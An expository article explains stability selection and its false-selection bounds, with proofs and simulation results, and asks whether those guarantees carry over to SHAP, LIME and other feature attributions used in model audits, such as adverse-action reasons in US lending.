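# Stability selection and feature attributions in model audits

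## Feature attributions, model audits and variable selection

Stability selection is a statistical procedure for deciding which variables in a dataset matter. It runs a variable-selection method many times, each time on a random half of the data, and keeps the variables that are selected often. Under certain conditions, a theorem limits how many of the kept variables are false on average. Feature attributions come from a different field, the explanation of machine-learning models. A feature is one input to a model, such as a loan applicant's income, and a feature attribution is a score for how much that input contributed to the model's output. People who audit models often rerun an attribution method and trust the features that repeatedly score highest. This reasoning resembles stability selection, but whether it has any of the same theoretical support is disputed.

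### How attributions work

An auditor usually examines a deployed model, which is already trained and stays fixed during the audit. The auditor runs the model on a set of data rows, called the audit sample, and computes attributions from the outputs. A local attribution explains the output for one row, while a global attribution summarises the model's behaviour over many rows.

SHAP is the local method that appears most often in this literature. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based it on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. In SHAP, the players are the features, and the payoff is the difference between the model's output for one case and its average output.

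Suppose a lender's model estimates the risk of default from two yes-or-no features, whether the applicant missed a payment last year and whether the applicant has high debt. The output is 4% for applicants with neither problem, 8% for high debt alone, 12% for a missed payment alone and 32% for both. If the four kinds of applicant are equally common, the average output is 14%. For an applicant with both problems, the attributions must add up to the 18 percentage points between 14% and 32%.

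SHAP scores come from revealing the features one at a time, starting from an estimate of 14%. Applicants with a missed payment average 22%, so revealing the missed payment first adds 8 points, and the debt then adds 10. If the debt comes first, it raises the estimate to 20%, which adds 6 points, and the missed payment then adds 12. The order matters because in this model each problem raises the estimate more when the other is present. SHAP averages the two orders, which gives 10 points for the missed payment and 8 for the debt. The same steps give the scores for the other three kinds of applicant.

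| Missed payment | High debt | Output | Score, missed payment | Score, high debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 32% | +10 | +8 |
| yes | no | 12% | +6 | −8 |
| no | yes | 8% | −10 | +4 |
| no | no | 4% | −6 | −4 |

The two scores in each row add up to the output minus 14. The scores in each column add up to zero, so a global version of SHAP usually averages their absolute values. Here that gives 8 for the missed payment and 6 for the debt.

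With M features, the SHAP value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S of the other features and v(S) is the average output when one knows only the features in S. The fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. Lundberg and Lee showed that, once v is settled, only this formula yields additive scores with three properties: the scores add up to the output, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's score never falls when a change to the model makes its contribution larger or leaves it the same. For a linear model with independent features the formula collapses to wᵢ(xᵢ − mean of xᵢ), the feature's coefficient times its distance from the average.

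Thirty features have more than a billion subsets, so software usually samples subsets or orderings. It also has to fill in the features it treats as unknown, usually with values drawn from other rows as though the features were independent. Because the sampling is random, two runs on the same case can give different scores.

Three other methods come up often:

- **LIME**, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, makes many altered copies of one case, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple linear model that gives the closest copies the most weight. The coefficients of that linear model serve as the scores.
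- **Integrated gradients**, from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, moves in a straight line from a neutral baseline input to the actual input and adds up how steeply the output changes with each feature along the way.
- **Permutation importance** is a global method. The auditor scrambles one feature across the rows and measures how much worse the predictions get. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, express it as a ratio of losses, so that 1 means no reliance on the feature and 2 means that scrambling doubles the model's loss.

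These methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a model that outputs the smaller of two numbers, with inputs of 1 and 3 and a baseline of 0 for both. Integrated gradients attributes the whole output to the first number, while the Shapley calculation attributes half to each. The researchers call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective". Neither calculation involves random sampling, so rerunning them would reproduce the disagreement exactly.

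### Scores and sets

Stability selection was developed for a different kind of method, one that returns a set of variables. The standard example is the lasso, a way of fitting a linear model that the statistician Robert Tibshirani popularised in 1996. Ordinary least squares picks the coefficients that minimise the squared prediction error. The lasso minimises the same error but caps the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, which pushes many of them to exactly zero. When the features are uncorrelated and on a common scale, the lasso moves each least-squares coefficient toward zero by the same amount, stopping if it reaches zero. If that amount is 1, coefficients of 5, 2, 0.4 and −0.3 become 4, 1, 0 and 0, so the lasso selects the first two features.

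An attribution method run on a model with the same four features would typically return four nonzero scores. A user can, however, tell LIME to report only K features, which it then picks with the lasso. Xiang, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *RoSHAP* that SHAP values in models made of decision trees are also often exactly zero, because a feature that plays no part in a prediction gets no score. Usually, though, the auditor has to make the set by hand, by keeping the k features with the highest scores. This top-k selection returns k features even if every input to the model is noise, whereas the lasso with a tight enough cap would select none.

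The lasso is used to find features that help to predict the outcome in a dataset, whereas an attribution describes how one trained model uses its inputs. That model may have learned relationships that do not hold in the world.

### What auditors use attributions for

US lenders have a legal use for short lists of features. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, entitles refused applicants to specific reasons. *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, from the trade body America's Credit Unions, explains that a lender cannot just say the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. Under *Comment for 1002.9*, part of the official commentary by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the regulation, the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered or scored, and must include every principal one. The commentary sets no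 fixed number but adds that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant. In practice this is close to top-k selection with k at about four, so if the fourth and fifth features swap ranks when the lender reruns the explainer, a refused applicant may get a different letter.

The commentary accepts several ways of choosing the reasons. One is to find the factors on which the applicant's score fell furthest below the average for all applicants. For a linear scoring model, this comparison uses the SHAP formula for independent features, wᵢ(xᵢ − mean of xᵢ). Another compares the applicant only with people who scored at or just above the pass mark, which can produce a different list of reasons from the same model. The duty to give reasons does not depend on how complicated the model is. In *Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB explained this for lenders that use machine learning. The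 CFPB withdrew the circular on May 12, 2025, but the commentary on reasons remains in effect.

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, people subject to a solely automated decision with significant effects have a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice applied that right to a credit assessment in a case involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria. It held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, and that handing over a complex formula is not enough. The ruling does not prescribe SHAP or any other attribution method.

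Auditors also search for proxies, which are features, such as a postcode, that can stand in for race or another protected trait. Fisher and colleagues did this for COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. They could not inspect the model, so they studied a class of models that predict the COMPAS score about equally well and calculated the most and the least that any of these models relied on race and sex. They concluded that race, sex and their potential proxies are probably not the dominant factors in the score. This conclusion assumes that at least one model in the class relies on those traits as much as COMPAS does.

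In US lending, the legal pressure to run such searches has weakened. Regulation B used to contain an "effects test", which could make a lending practice unlawful for its discriminatory effect even if the lender intended none. The CFPB removed that test in a rule of April 22, 2026, summarised on its *12 CFR Part 1002* page. According to the law blog Consumer Finance Monitor, the change took effect on July 21, and written arguments in the first lawsuit against it run until January 12, 2027. Two of the plaintiffs, BLDS and SolasAI, which lenders hire to check their compliance with fair-lending law, expect to lose business, according to National Mortgage News' *CFPB sued over new rule that would weaken fair-lending laws*. Two more organisations sued on October 29, as Rouzer (2026) announced in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* for the National Consumer Law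 Center, which is helping to represent them.

Developers also use attributions on their own models, to find faults and to document for reviewers what a model depends on. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity. It correctly classified 94% of held-out posts. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

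### Counting mistakes

A false selection is a kept feature that is unimportant, so auditors need to define importance before they count false selections. An auditor of that classifier who keeps "Posting" has made a correct selection if importance means that the deployed model uses the feature, but a false one if it means that the feature tells us something about how atheists and Christians write.

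Once the definition is fixed, there are two common ways to summarise the mistakes. The expected number of false selections is the average count over imagined repetitions of the whole study. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the average share of false selections among the features kept, with the share set to zero when no features are kept. Suppose half of all repetitions select ten features, one of them false, and the other half select a single feature, which is false. The expected number of false selections is 1, and the FDR is the average of 10% and 100%, or 55%. One false feature may seem tolerable in a list of ten, but much less so in a list of one. Both figures describe the procedure over many repetitions, not the probability that a particular feature on a particular list is false.

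### Stable under what?

"Stability" has at least four meanings in this literature, and they come apart easily.

The narrowest kind is stability when the auditor reruns the explainer on the same model, case and data, so that only the random draws inside SHAP or LIME differ. Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, reran standard explainers on a census dataset about income and found that the five top-ranked features changed between runs. Taking more draws fixes this by making the scores settle down. An explainer with no randomness, like the hand calculation above, always passes this test, but passing is not evidence of the other three kinds of stability.

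To assess stability under new data, the auditor keeps the model fixed and draws a fresh audit sample. A global ranking can shift because the new rows describe different people, even if the explainer computes every score exactly.

Retraining changes the model itself. Xiang and colleagues trained classifiers on a small cancer dataset with a very large number of genes, using three different splits into training and test data. All three runs classified the test cases perfectly, yet the top three genes differed from run to run. In a simulation with 1,000 features, ten of which carried real signal, the strongest of the ten got a SHAP score of about zero and ranked 669th in a single run, but ranked first over 1,000 rounds of resampling and retraining. The score of zero may have been correct, because a model built from decision trees can leave out a useful feature. Fisher and colleagues point out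 that models which predict about equally well can rely on quite different features, especially when features are collinear, meaning so strongly correlated that a model can use one in place of another. An auditor who retrains a model therefore learns about the training procedure and the data, and only indirectly about the model in use.

The fourth meaning concerns small changes to a single input. If an applicant's income rises by one dollar and the main reason for refusal switches from debt to length of residence, the explanation is unstable in this sense. But if the model itself has a sharp threshold at that income, the switch is accurate.

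Reports of a stable explanation do not always make clear which of these the auditor varied. If an auditor examines a lender's model and finds the same five features at the top in 95 of 100 reruns, what this shows depends on what changed between reruns.

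## What stability selection guarantees

In stability selection, each rerun uses different data. Meinshausen and Bühlmann designed the method in *Stability Selection* (2009) for datasets with far more features than rows, which are common in genetics. On such data, a single run of the lasso tends to select many features unrelated to the outcome. The number depends on how tightly the user caps the coefficients, and the usual way of setting the cap, by testing predictions on held-out rows, lets in too many. Meinshausen and Bühlmann wanted a limit on these mistakes that holds at the actual sample size, not just as the number of rows grows.

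### The algorithm

The base procedure is the selection method that the user reruns, most often the lasso. Hofner, Boccuto and Göker (2015), in *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations*, give the steps in a plain form:

1. Draw a random half of the rows, without replacement.
2. Run the base procedure on that half and let it select q features.
3. Repeat the first two steps, typically 100 times, with a new random half each time.
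4. Compute each feature's selection frequency, which is the share of the halves on which the base procedure selected it.
5. Keep the features whose selection frequency is at least τ, a threshold such as 0.9 that the user sets in advance.

With the lasso, the user can select exactly q features by loosening the cap on coefficient size until q features have entered. If the base procedure chooses how many features to select, q is the average number, and the sum of all the selection frequencies estimates it. That sum also limits the final list to at most q/τ features, since each must have a selection frequency of at least τ. Hofner and colleagues therefore advise making q large enough to allow the final list to include every feature that matters.

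In the original version, the user runs the lasso over a range of caps. A feature stays if its selection frequency reaches τ for at least one cap, and q is the number of features that the lasso selects anywhere in the range.

### The original theorem

Suppose the outcome is a weighted sum of the features plus random error. The important features, called signal features, are those with nonzero weights, and the rest are noise features. A false selection is a noise feature on the final list, regardless of how a deployed model uses it.

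Meinshausen and Bühlmann proved that, for any threshold above one half,

expected number of false selections ≤ q² / ((2τ − 1)p),

where p is the number of features in all. The theorem has two conditions.

One condition is that the selection of noise features is exchangeable. Roughly, this means that swapping the labels of any two noise features would not change the probabilities of what the base procedure selects. This holds if the noise features are independent draws from one distribution, unrelated to the signal. It can also hold if every pair of them has the same correlation. Hofner and colleagues explain that, in practice, each noise feature should have the same chance of selection, which means, for example, that all of them should be equally correlated with the signal features. This is a demanding requirement for real data. Meinshausen and Bühlmann concede that the condition is "perhaps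 stronger than one would wish" but see no way to get a result this general without something like it.

The other condition, which almost any sensible method meets, is that the base procedure does at least as well as random guessing at telling signal from noise. If 10 of 1,000 features are signal and the base procedure selects 50, random guessing would find 0.5 signal features on average, so the base procedure has to average at least that many.

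Together, the conditions cap the chance that the base procedure selects any given noise feature on a random half. A method at least as good as guessing selects the average noise feature with probability at most q/p. Exchangeability gives every noise feature the same selection probability, so this cap, 5% in the example, applies to each one. The remaining step is to show that a feature with at most a 5% chance of being selected on one half will rarely be selected on most of the halves.

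Meinshausen and Bühlmann suggest τ = 0.9 and q = √(0.8p) as defaults. Then 2τ − 1 is 0.8 and q² is 0.8p, so the bound on expected false selections is 0.8p/0.8p = 1. With 1,000 features, the base procedure can select about 28 on each half. To keep the probability of even one false selection below α, a user can take q = √(0.8αp) instead. For α = 5% and the same 1,000 features, q falls to about six.

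### Complementary pairs

Shah and Samworth (2013), in *Variable selection with error control*, raised two objections to this theorem. It applies to an idealised version of the method that uses every possible half of the data, and a dataset of only 15 rows already has 6,435 of them. It also assumes exchangeability, which they considered the more serious problem.

Their version changes the first step. Each time, the user draws two halves with no rows in common, called a complementary pair, and runs the base procedure on both. B pairs give 2B runs, and a feature's selection frequency is the share of those runs in which the base procedure selected it.

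Shah and Samworth also changed what the theorem counts. They write p_k for the selection probability of feature k, meaning the chance that the base procedure selects it on a fresh sample of half the size. A feature has low selection probability if p_k is at most some cutoff θ. Their theorem, again for τ above one half, is

expected number of low-probability features kept ≤ θ/(2τ − 1) × expected number of low-probability features that the base procedure selects on one half.

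The bound does not require either of the earlier conditions. The rows must be independent draws from the same distribution, but the bound holds for any base procedure and any number of pairs, even one.

The proof is short. Take one feature, k, and one pair of halves. Let a be 1 if the base procedure selects k on the first half and 0 if it does not, and let b record the same for the second half. Neither 1 − a nor 1 − b can be negative, so

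(1 − a)(1 − b) ≥ 0, which rearranges to a + b ≤ 1 + ab.

The product ab equals 1 only when the base procedure selects k on both halves. Now average over all B pairs. The average of (a + b)/2 is the selection frequency, f_k. The average of ab is the simultaneous selection frequency, g_k, which is the share of pairs in which k comes up on both halves. Hence

2f_k ≤ 1 + g_k.

So if f_k reaches τ, then g_k must be at least 2τ − 1. For example, a feature selected in 90% of the halves must be selected in both halves of at least 80% of the pairs.

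The two halves of a pair share no rows, and the rows are independent, so the results on the two halves are independent. The base procedure selects k with probability p_k on each half and therefore with probability p_k² on both. This is true of every pair, so g_k, the average over pairs, has expected value p_k². Different pairs reuse the same rows, but this does not change the expected value of the average, which does not depend on whether its terms are independent.

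Markov's inequality is a general fact about quantities that cannot be negative: the probability that such a quantity reaches a level t is at most its expected value divided by t. For g_k and t = 2τ − 1, this gives

P(f_k ≥ τ) ≤ P(g_k ≥ 2τ − 1) ≤ p_k²/(2τ − 1).

The last step is to add this up over the low-probability features. Each has p_k ≤ θ, so p_k² ≤ θp_k. Their p_k sum to the expected number of them that the base procedure selects on one half, which completes the proof.

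The bound is strong mostly because it squares the selection probability. A feature with a 5% selection probability has at most a 0.0025/0.2 = 1.25% chance of reaching a threshold of 0.6. Applying Markov's inequality directly to f_k, without using pairs, would give a bound of only 0.05/0.6, or about 8%.

Shah and Samworth give an example with p = 1,000 features, a base procedure that selects q = 50 of them, and τ = 0.6. They set the cutoff θ to the average selection probability, q/p = 0.05, so θ/(2τ − 1) = 0.05/0.2 = 0.25. On average, stability selection therefore keeps at most a quarter as many low-probability features (those with a selection probability of at most θ) as the base procedure would select on a single half of the data. The base procedure selects only 50 features in all, so the limit is at most 12.5. Meinshausen and Bühlmann's formula for false selections gives the same number,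 50²/(0.2 × 1,000). The two results match because, under Meinshausen and Bühlmann's two conditions, every noise feature has a selection probability of at most q/p, so every false selection is also a low-probability selection.

### What the second theorem leaves open

Without those conditions, the two counts can differ. Shah and Samworth's theorem covers features that the base procedure seldom selects, whether or not they are noise. Shah and Samworth defend this choice by arguing that stability selection depends on its base procedure, and that the most one can hope for is that it keeps the features the base procedure usually selects and drops those it usually does not. In a preprint of their study, Hofner and colleagues go further. They argue that if a noise feature is so strongly correlated with the signal that the base procedure selects it more often than average, it is hard to think of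 it as noise.

That may satisfy a biologist who wants leads to follow up, but it changes what counts as a mistake. In a simulation by Meinshausen and Bühlmann, only the first two of 200 features affected the outcome, and the third was correlated with both. Once that correlation exceeded 0.5, the lasso always selected the third feature as well. Its selection probability was therefore high, so the bound did not cover it, and raising the threshold does not exclude a feature that the lasso always selects.

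Only the last step of the proof requires a set of low-probability features. For any fixed set of features, the expected number kept is at most the sum of their p_k² divided by 2τ − 1. *2D Stability Selection* (2026) extends the theorem to arbitrary fixed sets in this way, for a variant that also adds random noise to the feature values. The set could be exactly the noise features, under any definition of noise, but the limit would then depend on how often the base procedure selects those features, which is normally unknown.

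The proof depends on the two halves being independent. If the user sets the lasso's cap by looking at all the rows, the selections in each half depend partly on the other half's rows, and the probability that a feature is selected in both may no longer be p_k². Fixing the cap before looking at the data, or setting it separately within each half, avoids the problem.

The subsamples are halves because a half is the largest size at which two subsamples can avoid sharing rows. *Extensions of stability selection using subsamples of observations and covariates* (Beinrucker, Dogan and Blanchard, 2014) generalised the theorem to smaller subsamples. With three thirds that share no rows, the factor θ/(2τ − 1) becomes θ²/(3τ − 2). For θ = 0.05 and τ = 0.9, that is about 0.004 instead of 0.06. But each run then has only a third of the rows, so signal features are harder to find. In the paper's experiments,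 subsample size made little difference to the results, and the main gain from smaller subsamples was in computing time and memory. Some statisticians would prefer subsamples larger than half because they lose less information, but these still have no bound of this kind.

Shah and Samworth also proved a limit on how many high-probability features the method leaves out. This limit requires a threshold below one half, whereas the limit on low-probability selections requires one above one half, so no single threshold gives both guarantees.

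### Sharper bounds from the shape of the distribution

A limit of 12.5 unwanted features is high, and the true number is usually far lower. Markov's inequality is exact only when the simultaneous selection frequency g_k takes just two values, 0 and 2τ − 1. In Shah and Samworth's simulations, g_k for a typical low-probability feature was instead usually zero, and larger values were progressively rarer. A stronger version of Markov's inequality applies if we make an assumption about the shape of this distribution.

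The milder assumption is that the distribution of g_k is unimodal, meaning it has a single peak. For small θ and thresholds up to 0.75, the factor 1/(2τ − 1) in the bound then becomes 1/(2(2τ − 1 − 1/(2B))), which is roughly half as large. Above 0.75, the factor becomes 4(1 − τ + 1/(2B))/(1 + 1/B).

The stronger assumption is r-concavity, which also restricts how heavy the tail can be. For a negative number r, a distribution f is r-concave if f raised to the power r is a convex function. As r rises from minus infinity to zero, the requirement tightens from unimodality to log-concavity. If the pairs were independent, g_k would follow a binomial distribution, which is log-concave. But the pairs reuse the same rows, and Shah and Samworth found log-concavity a little too strict. They settled on r = −1/2 for g_k and r = −1/4 for the ordinary selection frequency f_k. The resulting bound has no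 simple formula, so the user computes it numerically by finding the r-concave distribution with the permitted average that puts the most probability beyond the threshold, then multiplying that probability by p. Because part of this calculation uses f_k directly, the bound also works for thresholds below one half.

These are the limits on the expected number of low-probability features kept for the example with 1,000 features, q = 50 and B = 50.

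| Threshold τ | No shape assumption | Unimodal | r-concave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | none | none | 5.2 |
| 0.60 | 12.5 | 6.6 | 2.6 |
| 0.75 | 5.0 | 2.6 | 0.65 |
| 0.90 | 3.1 | 1.1 | 0.17 |

Assuming r-concavity, a user who tolerates 2.6 such features can therefore set the threshold at 0.6. With no shape assumption, the same tolerance requires a threshold of about 0.98, which fewer signal features will reach.

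Shah and Samworth recommend B = 50 pairs and θ = q/p, which treats every feature with a below-average selection probability as irrelevant, and they choose τ from the r-concave bound. They find that the choice of q matters surprisingly little. Using more pairs would take longer and could undermine the bound. Hofner and colleagues explain in their preprint that r-concavity amounts to a list of inequalities that lengthens as B grows, so it becomes more likely to fail. Unimodality does not have this problem. Both assumptions concern how g_k would vary across repetitions of the whole study, so a user with one dataset cannot check them directly, and the support for them comes from simulations.

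### Tests on simulated and real data

Meinshausen and Bühlmann tested their bound on features that almost certainly violate exchangeability. They took the feature values from two real datasets, one with 660 features describing yeast DNA and one with 4,088 bacterial genes, and generated the outcomes themselves so that they knew which features mattered. Across 72 settings, they varied the noise level and the number of signal features, which ranged from 1 to 12. They used q = √(0.8p) and a threshold of 0.6. Their formula then allows four false selections on average, although the paper gives the figure as 2.5. They found the number of false selections "remarkably well controlled" relative to 2.5. Stability selection made far fewer false selections than a lasso tuned on held-out data and found almost as many signal features.

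Shah and Samworth ran several hundred simulations with up to 2,000 features, for both numerical and yes-or-no outcomes. To find out which features had a low selection probability, they ran the base procedure on 50,000 fresh datasets in each setting. In the results they present, the average number of these features that the method selected exceeded the r-concave limit once, at 1.034 against a limit of 1. In almost all settings, the method found more than 75% of the signal it would have found with the best possible threshold, which is unknown in practice. It did less well when neighbouring features had correlations of 0.75 or more.

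These simulations check the count that Shah and Samworth's theorem covers. Hofner and colleagues counted noise features, which is closer to what most users care about. Their base procedure was boosting, which builds a model in small steps. Each step adds a small fraction of the effect of the feature that best explains the remaining errors, and the procedure stops once q features have entered. The datasets had 50 to 500 rows and 100 to 1,000 features, of which two, three or eight mattered. The features were independent in half of the settings, and neighbouring features had a correlation of 0.9 in the other half. The bound without shape assumptions held comfortably. The r-concave bound failed in a few settings where the researchers allowed only 0.05 expected false selections. In the preprint, which reports a slightly different design, the bounds failed in 1.2% of settings under unimodality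 and 4.0% under r-concavity, which is a good record given how strong the correlations were.

Stability selection selects fewer irrelevant features, but it also misses more of the features that matter. With 50 rows of data, each boosting run used only 25, and the method found very few of the relevant features. It also found a smaller share of them when features were correlated.

The best-known demonstration uses the bacterial gene data from DSM Nutritional Products, which measured riboflavin (vitamin B2) production and the activity of 4,088 genes in 115 samples of *Bacillus subtilis*. Meinshausen and Bühlmann picked six genes at random from the 200 most strongly associated with production, then applied the same shuffle across samples to the other 4,082. This preserved the correlations among the shuffled genes but removed their connection to riboflavin. In an ordinary lasso, only three of the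 six genes stood out from the shuffled ones, and the version tuned on held-out data included 14 shuffled genes. With stability selection, the first four genes to emerge were all unshuffled. When the researchers also randomised the lasso by varying the penalty on each coefficient from run to run, all six came ahead of every shuffled gene.

This result is encouraging, but the case was fairly easy. The shuffle also removed the correlation between the 4,082 genes and the six, and noise features correlated with signal features are the hardest to exclude.

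In unshuffled data, the truly relevant features are unknown, so researchers have to judge the selected features indirectly. Shah and Samworth used 62 samples of colon tissue, 40 from tumours and 22 normal, with 1,908 genes. They repeatedly held out 12 samples, ran stability selection on the rest and tried to classify the held-out ones. Calling every sample cancerous gives an error rate of 33.3%. With q = 8 and a limit of 0.5 on the expected number of low-probability genes selected, the original bound led to lists averaging 1.1 genes and an error rate of 21.7%. The r-concave bound lowered the threshold, which increased the average list to 5.1 genes and reduced the error rate to 15.8%. The extra genes evidently carried information about cancer, but this test cannot show whether each one matters in its own right or is only correlated with a gene that does.

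Hofner and colleagues applied boosting with stability selection to data on cells from 17 people with autism and 18 controls, to see which amino acids the two groups' cells used differently. The model had 57 candidate terms. They set q = 10 and allowed at most one expected false selection, which gave thresholds of 0.69 under r-concavity, 0.87 under unimodality and 1 with no shape assumption. Four amino acids were selected in every run and a fifth, valine, in 97% of them, so valine met the threshold under either shape assumption but not without one.

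A threshold of 1 does not guarantee the requested limit. With q = 10 and p = 57, the original formula gives a bound of 100/57, or about 1.75, expected false selections, even when only features selected every time are kept. When there are few features, the bound is low only if q is very small. For 30 features and a threshold of 0.9, the base procedure can select at most four features in each half-sample to keep expected false selections to one or fewer.

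A limit on expected false selections can also be uninformative when few features are selected. The review *An Update on Statistical Boosting in Biomedicine* compared boosting with and without stability selection on three gene datasets, and stability selection kept considerably fewer genes. On the breast cancer data it kept only one gene, whether the limit was one or three expected false selections. Because both limits allow at least one, neither rules out that the gene it keeps is usually a false selection.

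### Choosing the threshold

Meinshausen and Bühlmann report that results change little for thresholds between 0.6 and 0.9. Huang, Muller and Tarr (2025) dispute this in *Data-Adaptive Automatic Threshold Calibration for Stability Selection*, with an example in which the best thresholds lie outside that range. The problem is worst when there are few rows. In their hardest simulation, with 20 rows, 1,000 features and two signal features, even the signal features had low selection frequencies, and fixed thresholds of 0.6, 0.75 and 0.9 regularly missed them.

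Their alternative sets the threshold from the data. They first shuffle the outcomes so that no row keeps its own, and run stability selection on this scrambled dataset, where every feature is noise. They then discard any feature whose selection frequency in the real data is below the 95th percentile of the frequencies from the scrambled data. They rank the remaining features by selection frequency and split them at the point that best separates a high group from a low group. The lowest frequency in the high group becomes the threshold. This procedure roughly doubles the computing time. Over a range of simulations, the calibrated threshold did about as well as the best of the three fixed ones, and in the hardest setting it did better.

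The theorems, however, assume a threshold that the user fixes in advance. Markov's inequality limits the chance that a feature's selection frequency reaches a given level, but not a level chosen after looking at the frequencies. Huang and colleagues tested the original formula with their calibrated threshold in simulations. In all 24 combinations of setting, noise level and tolerance, the number of false selections stayed within the tolerance. But the formula needs a threshold above one half, and in the hardest setting the calibrated threshold centred on about 0.2, so they had to raise it to 0.501 in 88% of the runs. The method then kept between 0.01 and 0.18 features on average, too few to be useful when there were two to find.

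Bodinier, Filippi, Nøst and colleagues (2021), in *Automated calibration for stability selection in penalised regression and graphical models*, choose the threshold together with the penalty that controls the lasso's cap, by maximising a score for how stable the selection is. Integrated path stability selection instead averages over a range of penalties and gives much stronger bounds.

Nouraie and Muller (2024), in *On the Selection Stability of Stability Selection and Its Applications*, measure how well whole selected sets agree instead of how often each feature is selected. Their measure equals 1 if the base procedure returns the same set on every half and is close to 0 if the sets overlap no more than expected by chance. Values above 0.75 count as excellent and values below 0.4 as poor. They choose the smallest penalty at which the measure reaches 0.75, then use the original formula to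 calculate the threshold for a given error limit, or the error limit for a given threshold. Because the penalty depends on all the rows, the independence step in the proof doesn't strictly apply here either.

In simulations with two signal features among 500, this way of setting the penalty worked well, but so did two standard ones. All three gave both signal features selection frequencies of at least 0.994. The measure also took about 200 subsamples to stabilize, twice as many as users typically run.

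Nouraie and Muller then analyzed a version of the riboflavin data with 71 samples, without shuffling any genes. No penalty raised the stability measure to 0.75. At their fallback penalty, it settled just above 0.2, and the most frequently selected gene had a selection frequency of 0.606. A threshold of 0.6 would keep only that gene, and 0.75 would keep none. A dataset on gene activity in 120 rats gave similar results, with a top frequency of 0.640 and a stability of about 0.15.

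## The view that the guarantee extends to any importance score

Shah and Samworth's bound holds for any base procedure that selects or rejects each feature, not only for the lasso. In *Nonparametric IPSS*, Melikechi, Dunson and Miller (2024) use this generality to include importance scores. An importance score is any rule that uses the data to give each feature a number, with higher numbers for more important features. They turn a score into a base procedure by selecting every feature whose score reaches a cutoff. They state that their existing theory applies "without modification" and name Shapley values among the scores a user could choose.

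On this view, stability selection can use attributions even though they score every feature and select none. An auditor could compute global SHAP scores on random halves of the audit sample, apply a cutoff, count how often each feature passes, and report a list with a limit on the expected number of false selections. The theory also allows scores to be partly random, so the sampling noise in SHAP is not a problem if the auditor makes fresh draws for each half. Melikechi and colleagues see the main practical limitation as the amount of computation needed to repeat the scoring so many times.

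The theory of stability selection assumes only that some unknown set of features is important. An auditor can choose the definition of importance, but the theorem's conditions must then hold for that definition.

### Three ways to turn scores into a set

Suppose five features have global scores of 9, 5, 3, 2 and 1, which add up to 20. A fixed cutoff of 4 selects the first two features, and top-k selection with k = 4 selects the first four. A third rule selects the fewest features whose scores add up to a given share of the total. If the share is 80%, the scores must add up to at least 16, so the rule selects the first three features. *Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence* (Conti, Daka and colleagues, 2026) applies both top-k selection and the share rule to LIME and SHAP scores.

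If no feature mattered and all five scores fell to 0.5, the fixed cutoff would select no features, while the other two rules would each still select four. The drawback of a fixed cutoff is that the user needs to know the scale of the scores. A sensible cutoff for a model that predicts default in percentage points would make no sense for one that predicts losses in dollars.

The choice also affects the error bound through q, the average number of features selected. With top-k selection, q is k. With the share rule, the number selected can vary from one half of the data to the next, and q grows when importance is spread thinly over many features. Conti and colleagues prove that the size of the set is stable when the running total of the average scores passes the required share by a clear margin and the scores vary little between runs. In the example, two features cover 70% and three cover 85%,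 so the size is fairly stable at a required share of 80% but much less so at 84%.

They also ran both explainers repeatedly on the same cases, using the 80% rule. On datasets about diabetes and customer churn, SHAP produced the same set in every run for all 50 cases, while LIME did so for only five cases in each dataset. Only the explainer's random draws varied between runs, so the results don't show how q would behave on new data.

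Some selection rules make the bound useless. *RobustModelMaker* (Barnard, 2026) describes software that selects every feature with above-median importance on each resample and keeps those selected at least 70% of the time. This is top-k selection with k equal to half the features. For 100 features, the original formula gives an upper bound of 50²/(0.4 × 100) = 62.5 expected false selections, which is more than the 50 features selected on each resample.

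Barnard does not claim a guarantee for this rule. The paper adopts it because it works with all nine of the software's algorithms, and argues that the error-control theory "does not always translate to estimators outside the linear-model family". It also treats SHAP and permutation importance as tools for interpreting a finished model rather than as selection procedures. Melikechi and colleagues would answer that a cutoff turns either one into a selection procedure. They have a point about the mathematics, since Shah and Samworth's theorem is not restricted to linear models. But deriving a limit on false selections from that theorem requires a further condition on unimportant features, which could well hold for some scores and fail for others.

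### Integrated path stability selection

Melikechi and colleagues use a range of cutoffs instead of picking one. *Integrated Path Stability Selection* (Melikechi and Miller, 2024) introduced their method, IPSS, for the lasso. Melikechi and Miller considered the original stability selection method too cautious. In simulated data with 200 rows and 1,000 features, 20 of which mattered, the original method usually made no false selections but found few of the important features. A lasso tuned on held-out data found about 14 of the important features, along with more than 50 false ones.

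For importance scores, IPSS works as follows:

1. Draw B complementary pairs and compute every feature's score on each of the 2B halves.
2. For each cutoff in a range, compute each feature's selection frequency. The curve that shows how this frequency changes with the cutoff is the feature's stability path.
3. Replace each selection frequency x with (2x − 1)³, or with zero if x is below one half.
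4. Average these transformed values over the range of cutoffs. This average is the integral that gives the method its name.
5. Divide a constant, which comes from the error bound, by that average. The result is the feature's expected-false-positive score, or efp score.
6. Keep every feature whose efp score is at most t, the expected number of false selections that the user will tolerate.

The transformation in the third step gives much more weight to features that almost always pass. A selection frequency of 0.6 becomes 0.008, while 0.75 becomes 0.125, 0.9 becomes 0.512, and 1 stays at 1. The constant in the fifth step is about 0.05 by default, so a feature whose transformed values average 0.5 has an efp score of 0.1, and one whose values average 0.02 has a score of 2.5. A user who tolerates one false selection keeps the first feature and drops the second.

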